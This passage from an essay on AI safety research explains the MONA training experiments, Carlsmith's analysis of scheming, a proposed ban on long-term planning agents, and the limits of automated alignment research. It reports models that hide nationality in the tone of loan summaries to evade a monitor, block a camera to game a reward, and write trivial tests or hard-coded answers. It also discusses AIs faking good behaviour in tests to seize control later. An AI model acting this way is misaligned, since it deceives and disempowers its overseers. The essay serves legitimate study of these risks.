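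For example, suppose the grader gives a varied set of tests 0.95 and ten copies of a trivial test 0.90, and the programs then pass 70% and 100% of their tests. The experiment gave the test grade a tenth of the weight of the program's score, so in ordinary training the varied tests earn $0.095 + 0.70 = 0.795$ and the trivial ones earn $0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09$, which favours the trivial tests. When MONA trains the first step, it counts only the test gr
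ades, 0.095 and 0.09, which favours the varied tests.

In the second test, the model summarized a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

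The ordinary model scored well above that, and the monitor almost never objected. The model was signalling applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described one Welsh applicant's debt as very low compared with her income, though her expenses were just below her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little money to spare. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

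Outcome rewards can produce hidden reasoning even if nobody penalizes open reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, so the ordinary model earned a reward for doing so, but it still used tone instead. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing.

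The third test was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data, ordinary training ended with this hack 91.5% of the time and MONA ended with the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that started out always using it. When Farquhar and colleagues had training optimise over more steps, hacking became more common. When the approval signal was poor, though, the agent needed some of those extra steps to learn to complete the task.

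The results from a fourth environment were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this occasionally but always went back to honest bidding, so outcome rewards don't reliably produce multi-step hacks even when the hacks would earn more reward.

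### Where approval fails

The safety of approving steps depends on the quality and source of the approval. In the loan task, the researchers also tried approving a summary according to how well an unchanging copy of the model would decide after reading it. The hack came back because the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly predicted a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

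MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming test, models sometimes wrote a program that listed the right answer for each test case. A length penalty of 0.002 points per character removed the incentive to do this, since 500 characters cancelled out the reward for passing every test. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to spot, which is plausible if the steps are small. A step as large as an entire business plan leaves plenty of room for deception.

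Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, questioned whether the programming experiment shows as much as it seems to. Trivial tests are correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give them full marks, and MONA would not discourage them. Lindner, who helped develop MONA, replied that the grading model probably also scored thorough tests slightly higher, as a human would. The team hadn't run the experiment with a grader that checked only correctness. In the worked example, the effect depends entirely on a difference of 0.005 points. If trivial tests scored slightly higher, perhaps because they are easier to get right, a model trained with MONA would learn to write them.

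Filan also raised an objection by Richard Ngo. An overseer who approves an AI's first paragraph of a book has to imagine the rest. If the overseer imagines a bestseller but doesn't realize it would be propaganda for AI, the approval rewards a harmful long-run plan, even though training optimizes only one step at a time. MONA thus depends on the overseer being hard to fool about where a plan will lead.

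Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in the camera task with approval that a simple model had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent did not hack, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. So it is still unclear whether learned approval would be safe, useful or both after full training.

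It is also hard to estimate how much performance MONA sacrifices. MONA did better on the real goal in the programming test, but the researchers had designed that task so that the measured reward was misleading. With an accurate reward, as in Go, MONA would give up moves like AlphaGo's for no gain in safety. Its developers didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025. In the comments on their blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah were asked for results on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. They answered that they had tried more realistic settings early on but struggled to get any multi-step training to work on language models.

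### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Training can reward an AI only for results that occur before the reward is given, but the AI might come to care about later results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He uses "scheming" to mean behaving well in training in order to gain power later. Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the episode, which he defines as the period whose results can affect the AI's training.

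If an episode lasts a month, an AI that sacrifices some of that month's reward for a benefit next year will score worse, so training pushes against such behaviour. The same is true for any benefit that comes after the episode ends, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. No training can directly teach an AI to care about what happens in five trillion years. But if an AI realizes it can protect its long-term goal by scoring well for now, training no longer pushes against that goal, because the AI loses no reward by having it.

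Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An AI trained on month-long episodes gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If it then acquires a goal beyond the month, it already has most of the skills needed to pursue that goal. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that an AI trained to care about a whole year would more easily extend its concern to the indefinite future, but he can't find a good justification for it.

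Few companies could train an AI on many year-long attempts to maximize profit, so a developer might instead reward short pieces of work according to how much they seem likely to raise next year's profit. If this succeeds, the AI will want the profit itself, and the developer will have deliberately given it a goal that extends beyond the episode. The developer's judgements are also less precise than real results. The developer might recognize that a plan will make money in three years but miss the pollution it will cause, so an AI that cares about pollution would get the same rewards as one that doesn't.

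This also applies to MONA, where each step is its own episode and the approval explicitly concerns the long run. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training objective gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but the proof is about what training rewards, and a network may end up pursuing something else. They concede in their blog post that an agent might use a single step to commit its future selves to its own goals.

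Carlsmith offers arguments rather than experiments, and doesn't estimate how large the effect of episode length is. Researchers could measure it by training otherwise identical models on episodes of different lengths, then checking how often they give up reward for a benefit that arrives after the episode ends.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2024 that governments forbid the most capable long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. If the agent maximizes its future reward and people can withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it if it gets the chance.

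Cohen and colleagues doubt that safety tests can reveal whether an agent would seize control. A capable agent could recognize a test and behave well, and a test that gave it a real chance to seize control would be dangerous. They therefore want to ban developing sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Regulators would first have to decide what counts as long. The incentive that worries Cohen and colleagues depends on how far ahead the agent values its rewards, not on how many actions it takes or how long it works. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an inspector could look up that horizon in the training code.

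That check would miss some of the systems at issue. Carlsmith expects that developers may build long-term agents by combining models trained on shorter tasks, so no training run would need to reward a long-run result. If Christiano is right, a company could also end up with a long-term planner by repeatedly correcting a short-term one, without having designed it to plan. Controls on computing power cover more cases, but they also restrict large models that don't plan over long spans.

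How much the world would lose from a ban depends on who is right in the dispute about noise. If Barak and Edelman are right, the loss would be small, because short-term systems can supply most of AI's benefits. If long-range planning turns out to be a large advantage, countries and companies will have a strong reason to evade the ban.

### Alignment research as a test case

Several AI companies hope to use AI to automate alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Results can come very late, since a safety method may seem to work for years until a more capable system defeats it. In a 2025 essay on automating this research, Carlsmith pointed out that such long-run results are too slow and scarce to train on easily.

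A commenter objected that this would also prove that nobody could make a billion dollars on purpose. Suppose an owner gives an AI \$100,000 and promises a reward if the account later holds \$1 billion and another year of checks finds no wrongdoing. An AI that wants the reward and can plan wouldn't need to practice by making a thousand fortunes first, just as a human founder doesn't, and the owner wouldn't need to understand its strategy.

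The arrangement works only while the owner can still withhold the reward. If an AI takes control, nobody can withhold the reward or train a better system, so waiting for failures is useless against the one that matters most.

A record without failures doesn't help much either. After 300 independent trials without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the risk per trial is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million trials, any of which could cause the disaster. These estimates also assume that the trials resemble the future. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would have a perfect record up to that point.

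Researchers can still get quick feedback by staging small failures, as in the loan and camera tasks, and reviewers can check a proof or repeat an experiment within days. But to approve a safety method for a much more capable system, a reviewer has to predict that the method will work against strategies nobody has seen yet. Training an AI to produce research that reviewers approve of will also teach it to exploit any mistakes in that prediction.
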